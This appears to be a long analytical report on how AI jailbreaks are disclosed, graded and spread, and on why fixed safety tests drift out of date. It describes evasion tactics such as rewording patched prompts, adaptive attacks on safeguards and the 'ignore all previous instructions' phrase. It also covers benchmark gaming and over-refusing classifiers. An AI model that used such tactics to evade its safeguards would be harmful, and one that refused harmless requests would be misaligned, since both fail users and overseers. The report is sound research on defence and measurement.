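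A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, because attackers can't use a technique they don't have. This ranking is right for a company deciding what to fix immediately.

However, the scale could give discoverers the wrong incentive. Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, so someone who reports a jailbreak quietly may wait longer for a fix than someone who publishes it. If companies also tied rewards to the rating, they would pay less for quiet reports, which they want most. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so for now the incentive to publish is more attention and a faster response rather than money.

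A company could avoid this by giving each jailbreak two ratings. It would use the current rating to set priorities, and base rewards and credit on the rating the jailbreak would have had if its discoverer had published it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade jailbreaks themselves and look better if the grades are low. A non-disclosure agreement helps keep the grade low on this scale because it keeps the technique confidential. Somebody also has to decide which reporters are trusted.

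An easy technique that someone reports in confidence is harder to score. It could get zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it quiet, or the full score because it's so easy to find that it might as well be public. The full score seems safer, because if one person found the technique in an afternoon, others probably have too, and they may not keep it quiet.

### How far software is a good model

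Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to copy the way the software industry handles security faults. Since 1988 the coordination centre CERT/CC has taken reports from researchers, passed them to every affected company and published advisories once fixes were available. Researchers traditionally kept a fault private for a few months and could then publish it, so no company could keep it secret indefinitely. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

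Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already works somewhat like this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure after the Fable 5 order, since Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is much more closed. They may be right, but information about such weapons could also justify more secrecy.

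The comparison with software faults works well when one jailbreak affects several companies' models, just as one fault can affect many products. It works less well for fixes, because blocking a jailbreak can mean refusing honest users who ask for similar things, as the new Fable 5 classifier did. Repairing a software fault normally removes something that no honest user wanted. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Their reply addresses the time needed, but not how many harmless requests the company would also block.

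People also need to hear about software faults because they often have to install the fix themselves. When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a classifier, every user gets the change at once without installing anything. The main reason to publish a patched jailbreak is therefore accountability, since the public and governments would otherwise not know how often safeguards fail or how long companies take to respond. A general description would be enough for that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

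A full jailbreak prompt can stay dangerous after a fix because someone may be able to alter it until it works again. Software has a similar problem with attackers who study patches, but altering a jailbreak may only require rewording a sentence.

People can also agree more easily on whether a software exploit works, because it either gives access to the system or doesn't. Anthropic and Pliny disagreed about whether the answers came from Fable 5 and whether they were dangerous. Judging the danger takes an expert in the subject, so the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would bring in specialists to check answers as well as staff to handle reports. It would also depend on companies choosing to cooperate. Anthropic paused external safety testing in early September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), which leaves outsiders more to find after a model is in use.

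## Predicting how exploit knowledge will spread

A company that wants to find jailbreaks early has to guess where the next ones will appear. The most detailed record of how jailbreaks move between platforms, by Shen and colleagues, stops in December 2023. Research on creators could help to fill the gap, through an argument by analogy:

1. Creators spread tactics for gaming recommendation systems in certain ways. For example, a few groups account for most of the activity, and creators who compete with one another keep valuable tactics in closed groups.
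2. Users of AI assistants resemble creators in the respects that produce these patterns.
3. Knowledge of exploits will therefore probably spread in the same ways.

The second step is the doubtful one. Jailbreakers and video creators both deal with a closed system that a company can change without notice, and both learn by comparing results. But a video format can lose its value when a rival copies it, whereas a jailbreak doesn't, and a company can block a jailbreak overnight. Whether these differences matter depends on what makes any new practice spread.

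### Three theories of how practices spread

Everett Rogers popularised the study of how new ideas spread in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which drew on more than 500 earlier studies. According to Rogers, people considering something new ask whether it is better than what they have, fits their habits, is easy to understand, can be tried first and visibly works for others. The number of adopters usually rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve.

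Iowa farmers took more than ten years to adopt hybrid corn, a classic case in the study of how innovations spread. Most planted it on only part of their land at first. By contrast, someone can try a jailbreak in a minute without understanding it, and has often already seen a screenshot of it working.

People may also need to hear about something from more than one person before they adopt it. *Complex contagions* (Centola, 2022) distinguishes simple contagions, such as gossip, which spread through a single contact, from complex contagions, which people adopt only after several contacts have. People may wait because the new thing is more useful when others have it, or because they fear disapproval, doubt it is worth the effort, or need others' excitement to motivate them. On Facebook, popular photos spread as a simple contagion, but most people who changed their profile pictures to support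 same-sex marriage did so only after several friends had.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the effect of repeated contact on 1,528 people. Each had a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and received an email whenever one of them joined a new health forum. Some networks were clustered, meaning that a person's buddies were also linked to one another, while others had random links. Membership spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks and reached 54% of people, compared with 38% in the random ones, even though random links should carry news to distant people faster. A second email made people significantly more likely to join.

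That result may not apply to jailbreaks. Members supplied most of the forum's content, so it was presumably more useful once others had joined, whereas a jailbreak is just as useful to a lone user. Researchers also disagree about the general lesson. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* argues that links between distant groups can slow the spread of behaviours that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that such links speed it up if people sometimes adopt with less encouragement than usual. Many members of jailbreak forums probably need little encouragement to try something new.

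The third theory concerns where new practices start. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) describes "lead users", who meet a need before most people do and expect to benefit a lot from a solution. In the studies the book reviews, between 10% and nearly 40% of users had developed or modified a product. After the windsurfer Larry Stanley began jumping waves on a board with footstraps, about ten people who sailed together had their own versions within a day or two. Hobbyists who write jailbreaks are similar, although many mainly gain amusement and recognition. Von Hippel counts enjoyment of problem-solving as a reason to innovate.

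The same book calls information "sticky" when it is hard to move. A jailbreak prompt isn't sticky, because anyone can copy it, so it should spread as a simple contagion. Knowing how to rewrite a prompt after a patch is much stickier. People probably learn that skill by watching others and trying it repeatedly, so Centola's complex contagion is a better model for it. If so, prompts should spread widely but stop working when the company patches them, while the skill should stay in small groups and remain useful after the patch.

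### How far users of assistants resemble creators

Jailbreakers get an answer or a refusal within seconds, while creators wait days for views that could have many causes, so working jailbreaks should spread faster than creators' tactics, and failed ones should disappear sooner. But in the tests by Gasmi and colleagues, 45% of attempts drew a partial or ambiguous reply, so two users could see the same answer and disagree about whether the jailbreak had worked. Fast replies also do little to help users judge ordinary prompting tips, whose effects are usually too small to notice. People who use such tips are in much the same position as those who faced obscure ranking rules in the experiment by Popowski and colleagues.

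Content creators compete for the same viewers, so they have a reason to keep a good tactic to themselves. A jailbreak works as well for the thousandth user as for the first, which favours fast, open sharing. However, each extra user makes the AI company more likely to notice it, and Discord users asked one another not to repost prompts for this reason. Companies that want ChatGPT to recommend their products are more like creators, because an answer has room for only a few brands.

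According to von Hippel, a community that shares information can form when some people know something that isn't generally known, some are willing to reveal it freely and others have a use for it. Hobbyist jailbreakers meet all three conditions. Most earn nothing from their prompts, so they lose less than a professional YouTuber would by giving one away, which favours open sharing. Bounties and paid services make people less willing to reveal what they know, so exploits are more likely to spread privately.

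*Portability.* In 2023 a good jailbreak often worked on several companies' models. Shen and colleagues found that the most effective prompts, mostly written for ChatGPT, succeeded in 91% to 97% of attempts on four other models, though one of these hardly refused anything even without a jailbreak. In 2025 Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each of their prompts in 71 ways, for example by adding an emotional appeal. Only 12 of the 71 methods (16.9%) succeeded more than 2% of the time on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The studies measured different things, but jailbreaks have probably become less portable. That slows their spread, because fewer people can use each one and a single company's patch can make it useless.

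Fast patches shorten the time a jailbreak spreads publicly and give anyone who wants to keep using it a reason to hide it. One of the five most effective jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI then blocked many jailbreak prompts in a version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, but changing 10% of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Companies can now act much faster. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier less than three weeks after the government's order.

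Legal risk should slow the spread of jailbreaks and move it towards groups whose members trust one another, because fear of punishment is one reason people wait for reassurance from others. Someone who posts jailbreaks on X may lose an account, as may a creator who joins an engagement pod, but selling a jailbreak to criminals could have much worse consequences. Legal risk probably has little effect on someone who only wants help with a gory scene for a novel.

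*Using AI to find exploits.* Gasmi and colleagues used software to rewrite and test prompts, in a design that called for 126,414 combinations of prompt, method and model. In 2023, that much work would have taken a whole forum. People who can do it alone have less need to share what they find, so AI makes exploits more likely to spread privately. It also helps people find a new exploit faster after a patch. Companies can use the same approach to find exploits before a release.

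AI agents can also spread information among themselves. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracked what 18,350 agents mentioned in 1,818 online communities. Injection techniques, which plant instructions or code for another system to process, were mentioned in 288 of those communities. Each active community led to an average of 1.09 new ones. Any figure above 1 means a topic keeps spreading, but at this rate the number of newly active communities takes about eight rounds to double. The study counted mentions rather than use, so it would presumably include warnings about injection.

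The analogy therefore works best for people who game assistants that recommend or rank things, because these people compete with each other for money. Public jailbreaks should spread faster than creators' tactics and stop working sooner. Jailbreakers also use closed groups, but mainly to avoid patches, so a company that patches faster will probably push more of them into closed groups.

### An illustrative calculation

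This example uses invented numbers to compare public and private exploits. Suppose a public exploit starts with 10 users and the number doubles every three days, so that after t days there are 10 × 2^(t/3) users. The company notices when there are 5,000, which takes about 27 days, and patches the exploit seven days later.

The exploit lasts about 34 days and reaches about 25,000 users. If everyone who has it uses it daily, total use is the area under the growth curve. This area equals the increase in users multiplied by 3/ln 2 (about 4.33), or roughly 109,000 user-days. A private group of 200 people who use an exploit daily for 180 days accumulates 36,000 user-days.

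| Users when the company notices | Days until the patch | Users at the patch | Total user-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 2,500 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 5,000 | 22,000 |
| 5,000 | 34 | 25,000 | 109,000 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 101,000 | 436,000 |

If the company notices the public exploit at 5,000 users instead of 500, the exploit lasts only ten days longer but gets ten times as much use. The public exploit and the private group's exploit get equal use if the company notices the public one at about 1,650 users. If it notices sooner, the private exploit gets more use, even though the group has far fewer members.

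About 80% of the public use happens in the week between the company noticing the exploit and patching it. If the company still noticed at 5,000 users but patched it in one day, total use would fall to about 27,000 user-days, less than the private group's. For an exploit growing this fast, quick patching can matter as much as early detection.

The private figure is probably too generous. If each member has a 1% monthly risk of leaking, as assumed earlier, a group of 200 can expect two leaks a month. That risk would have to be about 0.06% for the group to have even a 50% chance of keeping the secret for six months.

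Real exploits won't spread at a constant doubling rate either. In the simulations in *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026), items that went viral spread slowly at first, then took off once they reached a well-connected part of the network. If the company noticed at that point and the number of users then doubled every two days, there would be about 57,000 by the time of the patch instead of 25,000. Growth must also slow eventually, as the people who want the exploit get it. A company that reads the right forum could notice the exploit when it has only ten users.

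User-days don't measure how much harm an exploit causes. Most of the 25,000 may be curious people who try the exploit on something harmless, while a private group of 200 could consist largely of criminals.

### Six predictions for 2027

#### Companies will block most universal jailbreaks before the prompts become public

Fewer than a quarter of the universal jailbreaks that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI confirms in 2027 will have appeared in full on a public site before the company blocked them. Finding a replacement for a blocked jailbreak takes much longer than it used to, so people who discover one have more to lose by publishing it. Pliny the Liberator's decision in July 2026 to withhold a claimed universal jailbreak may be one sign of this.

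Figures from Reddit also seem to support this prediction, but they are weak evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. The share of posts about jailbreaking was 3.8% in March 2023 and later fell to 0.4%. Dai and colleagues generally read such declines as a sign that a subject has lost its novelty. Some of the discussion had probably also moved to r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which was just as public and grew rapidly before Reddit banned it.

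Many jailbreakers want recognition, which is a strong reason to doubt the prediction, but they can get much of it by announcing a jailbreak without releasing the prompt. The prediction is wrong if the companies confirm at least ten universal jailbreaks and a quarter or more were already public in full. Fewer than ten cases would be too little evidence to judge it.

#### Most paid services will run on free models

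By the end of 2027, more than half of the working services that sell unrestricted AI will run on models that anyone can download, rather than on jailbroken commercial assistants. A patch can't shut down a service that controls its own copy of a model. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar shift in the trade in hacking tools. The tools were hard to use, so buyers needed help, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. They also cite a 2023 study which found that 212 jailbreaking services depended on only eight underlying services, which suggests that many sellers are resellers.

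But customers may not want the free models. Another study that Hughes and colleagues cite examined 160 forum threads and found a lot of interest in jailbreaking mainstream assistants but very little successful use of products made for criminals. If the best commercial models stay well ahead, sellers could charge more for access to them. A survey of at least 50 working services would refute the prediction if half or more relied on jailbroken commercial assistants.

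#### Jailbreaks will move between public platforms in under ten days

In 2023, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to spread from Reddit or Discord to websites that collect prompts. Jailbreaks that first appear in public in 2027 and reach a second public platform will take an average of less than ten days to do so. People can copy a prompt in seconds, and if companies patch quickly, a prompt that hasn't spread within three weeks will often have stopped working.

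The main problem with this reasoning is that people also copy prompts that no longer work. A website that collects jailbreaks may add old ones for years, which would raise the average. Researchers could also miss a prompt's first appearance. The prediction is wrong if a study that tracks at least 100 jailbreaks across several platforms finds an average of ten days or more.

#### Useless tips will outlast dead jailbreaks

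Some of the prompting tips and jailbreaks shared in late 2026 will have no measurable effect by mid-2027. In the second half of 2027, people will still be recommending a larger share of the ineffective tips than of the ineffective jailbreaks. Users can tell immediately from a refusal that a jailbreak has failed, but they will often still get a good answer after adding a useless phrase to a prompt.

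Tips for detecting bots could be especially persistent. Some social media users test a suspected bot by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and seeing whether it obeys. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) treats this as a way for citizens to resist misinformation, but warns that newer bots may withstand the test and then pass for real people. A user whose test misses a bot may therefore conclude that the account is human and keep recommending the test.

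Prompting tips might also disappear if assistants get better at working out what people mean, because users may stop caring about exact wording and have no reason to exchange advice about it. Researchers can check the prediction by testing 100 tips and 100 jailbreaks from late 2026, setting aside those that still work, and counting new recommendations of the rest. The prediction is wrong if people keep recommending the failed jailbreaks as much as the useless tips.

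#### A small minority will still write many of the jailbreaks

In any collection of at least 1,000 public jailbreaks from 2027, the most active 5% of accounts will have posted at least 20% of the prompts. In the 2023 data, 3.5% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks posted about 18% of them. Writing new prompts takes more skill than copying old ones, and lead users have more reason than others to learn that skill.

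AI could change this by letting beginners generate their own variants, but it could equally help the most active people produce even more. More fundamentally, a correct prediction would only weakly support the analogy with creators, because a few people do much of the work in almost any online community. A share below 20% would count against both the prediction and the analogy.

#### Most public jailbreaks will work on only one company's assistants

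If researchers try at least 100 jailbreaks posted in 2027 on the current assistants of three companies, more than half of those that work at all will work on only one company's assistants. A jailbreak counts as working on a company's assistants if it succeeds in at least one attempt in ten. In the tests by Gasmi and colleagues, prompts from Discord did better against Anthropic's models than OpenAI's (3.9% against 1.6%), while prompts from GitHub did better against OpenAI's (1.8% against 0.9%). The differences are small, but they suggest that the companies' safeguards have different weaknesses.

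The companies also use similar training methods, so their models may share weaknesses that people haven't found yet. People may prefer to share prompts that work on several assistants, which would make such prompts a larger share of the jailbreaks posted online than of jailbreaks in general. The prediction is wrong if half or more of the working prompts succeed on assistants from at least two companies. Companies would then have a stronger reason to warn one another about the jailbreaks they find.

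## Evaluation drift: how shared tactics make tests misleading

When a company tests its assistant against jailbreaks, the easiest ones to find are those people have already posted. If users then change tactics faster than the company changes the test, the assistant can keep passing while more and more people get past its safeguards. This growing gap between a fixed test's results and what the test was meant to measure is evaluation drift.

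The problem is older than AI assistants. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that researchers kept using collections of network intrusions from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although they were obsolete within two years of release.

### Telling drift from similar problems

A score can also go out of date because the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that companies update models without changing their names, so an assistant that passed a test in June may behave differently in July. *The Moving Target* (2026) looked at eight updates to four lines of open chat models and found that safety scores typically moved by about 7.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) from one release to the next. The sample is small, but it suggests that an old score is weak evidence about a new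 version.

Running the old test again can reveal such a change. But two runs on an unchanged model can also differ, because its answers vary and the AI judge grading them makes mistakes, so a tester has to measure this noise first. An overall score can also hide a change. When the researchers who built the calibrated instrument trained two models on subtly harmful medical advice, the damage showed up only in particular kinds of behaviour.

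Sometimes a test becomes too easy. Several models now score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Those scores may be accurate, but they no longer show which model is better.

Test answers can also leak into training data, which lets a model score well from memory. This can happen even if users' behavior hasn't changed since researchers wrote the test.

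A tester can separate these problems with three checks: rerun the old test, write new requests that use the old tactics, and try the tactics people are using now. If the old test's score has changed by more than noise would explain, the model or the product around it has changed. If the assistant resists the old prompts but not new requests built on the same tactics, it has probably learned those particular prompts. If only the current tactics work, the test has drifted. More than one of these problems can occur at once.

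### The gap in numbers

The share of attempts that succeed in real use depends on which tactics people choose and how well each one works:

field success rate = (u₁ × s₁) + (u₂ × s₂) + …

Here u is the share of attempts that use a tactic, and s is that tactic's success rate. A fixed test uses the same success rates but keeps the shares from when it was designed.

Suppose everyone used one tactic when the company built its test, and that tactic now succeeds 2% of the time. Newer tactics succeed 20% of the time and make up 70% of attempts. The test still gives a success rate of 2%, but the actual rate among users is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.6%.

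| Situation | Old tactic succeeds | New tactics succeed | Test reports | Field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old tactic | 2% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 70% of attempts use new tactics | 2% | 20% | 2% | 14.6% |
| The company then halves the old tactic's success | 1% | 20% | 1% | 14.3% |
| The company halves the new tactics' success instead | 2% | 10% | 2% | 7.6% |

The last two rows show how drift can misdirect a company's work. If the company halves the old tactic's success rate, the test score also halves, but users are barely affected. Halving the success rate of the new tactics nearly halves the field rate without changing the test score.

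Jailbreakers switch to whatever works, so an old test will usually make safeguards look stronger than they are. Statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap.

The formula gives equal weight to a gory story and instructions for a weapon, and it assumes that a tactic works as well for a tester as for a practised user. Outsiders also have to guess the shares, because only the company can see what people type.

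### Two theories of adaptation

The formula doesn't explain why people change tactics. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who can change what the Jury sees, at a cost. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books in admissions. Parents can then improve their children's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

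In the model, f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. The Contestant picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

A rejected Contestant gains 2 by being accepted, so they change whenever doing so subtracts less than 2 from their payoff. The Jury wants the largest possible share of its decisions to be right about what Contestants were like before they changed.

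Suppose a book costs 0.02 and the school wants children whose homes already have more than 100 books. If it asks for 100, a family with only ten will buy the other 90 for 1.8 and get in. If it asks for 200, buying enough books is worthwhile only for families that started with more than 100. The school now admits the children it wanted, but a family with 150 books has to buy 50 more even though its child was already one of them. Safety classifiers with a wide margin similarly make honest users go to extra trouble to show that they are harmless.

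In the model, Contestants know the rule and cannot learn from one another. Users of an assistant have to discover what its safeguards block, and they share what they find. In the model's terms, sharing lowers the cost of gaming. If finding a jailbreak costs 5 and using it is worth 2, nobody will search for one just to use it. But if an enthusiast who enjoys the search posts the result, and copying it costs 0.1, everyone who reads the post has a reason to use it. The company then sees gaming jump suddenly from almost none to a lot.

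Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from the model's effect on the world. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people are using that model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

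PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with each case Z drawn from D(θ)

Evaluating a new model is difficult because changing the model also changes the data it will face. A fixed test avoids this difficulty by using data that an older model attracted, but the result can be quite different from how the new model performs on the data it attracts itself.

Companies usually respond by repeatedly retraining on the latest data. Suppose an event would happen 70% of the time without a forecast, and a forecast above 50% raises that frequency by a fifth of the excess. After a forecast of 70%, the event happens 74% of the time. Retraining gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the frequency to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. They prove that retraining reaches this point if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped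 and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data.

Jailbreaks may violate that last condition, because one popular post can change what thousands of people type. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, names this kind of smoothness assumption as the main difference from models such as strategic classification, which start from what people want.

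The original theory also assumes that the same model will face the same data whenever a company deploys it. That assumption fails for an assistant that hasn't changed in six months, because its users have spent those months sharing tactics. Later work relaxes the theory's assumptions. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, covers versions in which people influence their neighbours or lose trust after bad predictions, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends its results to settings where the past also affects the data.

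### Users move to tactics the test lacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of this process in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data, then tested it on the following nine without updating it. The data ran from February to December 2023 and contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests.

The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% by the end. A company still quoting the first figure would have understated its detector's miss rate by a factor of about 27, although the detector still caught roughly 19 jailbreaks in 20.

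Nobody outside the AI companies knows what people typed each day in 2023, so Piet and colleagues partly simulated it. They took archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks and drew ten prompts for each day. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who mostly choose prompts with many votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who choose prompts that are gaining votes quickly. The website supplied only 76 different jailbreaks, so these results depend heavily on how the popularity of a few dozen prompts rose and fell.

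The simulated users also knew nothing about the detector, so the drift came entirely from changes in which jailbreaks were popular. Real users would have noticed which prompts the detector blocked and stopped using them. A classifier in a popular product could therefore become outdated faster than this one did.

### Companies train against published prompts

AI companies and the people who build tests read the same forums. Blocking every jailbreak found there helps, since many people only copy what others have posted. But if a test is drawn from those forums, a company's score on it will improve more than its product does.

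*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall score correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop for any classifier was 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

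These drops are hard to interpret because the two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were, so a classifier that never blocked anything would have scored about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. One of Meta's classifiers lost 26 points, but by Young's figures it caught about 22% of the harmful prompts in the public set and 19% in the new one, so most of its drop came from the different mix of prompts. The top classifier did catch a much smaller share of harmful prompts, about 91% in the public set and 30% in the new one.

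That still doesn't show that the top classifier had trained on the public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and they were less openly harmful than the public ones, so they may just have been harder. Testing new requests in the old style would have helped separate the two explanations.

For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests twice, once plainly and once inside known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have been refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Such a defence would miss new styles of jailbreak and block innocent prompts written in the old style. Other explanations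 are possible, such as grading errors or models that didn't understand the altered requests.

Newer studies fit this pattern but don't prove it. *JailMeter* (2026) found that published attack methods generally succeed less often against newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that fixed templates almost never worked on recent Anthropic models, while attempts that adapted to the model succeeded far more often. Those models would have scored almost perfectly on a test made only of old templates.

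### Companies compete for places in a ranking

Rankings give AI companies a reason to game tests too. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to estimate each model's strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of the time.

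The Arena should be harder to game than a fixed test because users keep asking new questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena contests involving 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model raises the result even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The paper reports inconsistent simulation results for the size of this advantage, about 100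 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another.

Users' questions also help companies prepare their models for the Arena, because many are repeated. Companies that connect their own models receive what users type to those models, and Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

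Singh and colleagues tested how much this helps by training three copies of a model that differed only in how much Arena data they received. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a test made from difficult Arena questions.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

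Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model gets better at the test without getting better in general. That may be too harsh, because Arena questions come from real people, and a model that answers them better has improved at something, even if its score on a multiple-choice exam hasn't. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained to the Arena about how rarely its model appeared. The Arena's organisers had allowed private testing, so the companies weren't breaking the rules.

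The questions people ask on the Arena also change in ordinary ways. The share in languages other than English grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. By then many older models had stopped receiving questions, so their scores still reflected what people used to ask.

### The baseline for harm moves

A test can also go out of date even if users and the model stay the same, as the Log4Shell example in Anthropic's draft severity scale shows. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021.

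Anthropic describes a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker no advantage and gets the lowest rating. The severity falls because "the baseline moved", in Anthropic's words, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

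This kind of drift usually makes a test too alarming, whereas a change in users' tactics usually makes it too reassuring. A safety test with a fixed list of dangerous answers will still count some that anyone can now find with a free tool. The company may then keep blocking harmless work to protect its score. The baseline can also move the other way, if a new tool supplies the steps missing from a partial answer that used to be useless.

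Shared tactics also change the baseline for judging how much a jailbreak helps attackers. Once a method is on a public forum, an assistant that explains it adds less to what they already have. Companies that grade jailbreaks of their own assistants could misuse that argument, so someone outside the company should check what was available at the time.

### What it costs to keep a test current

Testers can keep gathering prompts from forums, as Gasmi and colleagues did for PromptTrend, but they need to sort most of what they find. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 prompts that an earlier project had labelled as jailbreaks, read more than 1,600 of them by hand and kept about 900. Public collections also miss what people share in closed groups.

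A company can instead collect test prompts from its own traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety classifier in commercial use whose developers built test sets from real requests. This is the only direct way to learn the usage shares in the drift formula, but it means storing and reading what customers type. It can also miss successful jailbreaks that nobody recognised. The developers published their test sets, so others can check the work, but any company can also train on the prompts.

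*Private test sets.* Maple and colleagues keep their prompts secret and show them only to approved auditors and researchers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much such measures help by multiplying the severity of each weakness in a test by its likelihood. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and a likelihood of 1.0, so the risk is 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24. These numbers are expert guesses, and McGregor also worked on the MLCommons benchmark, which follows much of this advice.

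Keeping a test secret makes it less useful to science, as McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, and the public has to trust whoever runs it. Several contributors to the MLCommons benchmark work for companies that develop AI models, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process.

A private test can also leak when it is used, because testing a closed model usually means sending the prompts to the company that owns it, which can then read them. The MLCommons team tested only open models, which anyone can run on their own computers. Even so, the team's jailbreaks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a company could prepare for the tactics without seeing the prompts.

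Human testers who change their approach after each refusal imitate real users better than a fixed list of prompts can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used a competition with $20,000 in prizes and argues that human testers often outperform automated ones. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers each attacked ten combinations of a model and a type of task. Each assignment added $30 to a bounty pool, which totaled about $38,000 for one round, on top of base pay.

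Workers succeeded in only 1.5% of their attempts against GPT-5 Mini, but they averaged about 33 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 36% of the tasks. A test that runs each prompt once would miss most of these successes. Extra training reduced the share of tasks they beat to about 12%.

A bounty such as OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak can reveal a tactic that no test contains. But it doesn't show how many people use the tactic, which determines how much the tactic adds to the field rate. An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or people with a working jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret.

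User reports are easy to collect, and users noticed that Claude Code had got worse before the decline showed up in Anthropic's evaluations. Staff then have to do the harder work of separating real faults from bad luck. Reports also don't show how common a fault is, as with the complaints about Fable 5's filters.

### Whether regular renewal is enough

Drift may be small, however, wherever people renew their tests, and Piet and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They had a detector label each week's prompts and retrain on its own labels. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged one ordinary request in 1,000, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for one they didn't retrain. Paying people to label everything would not have improved the result further.

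That worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023. The researchers also tried two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in the detector's training data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A detector that labels its own data can't learn from attacks it misses. If a company builds its new test from the attacks its detector catches, the test will miss the same attacks.

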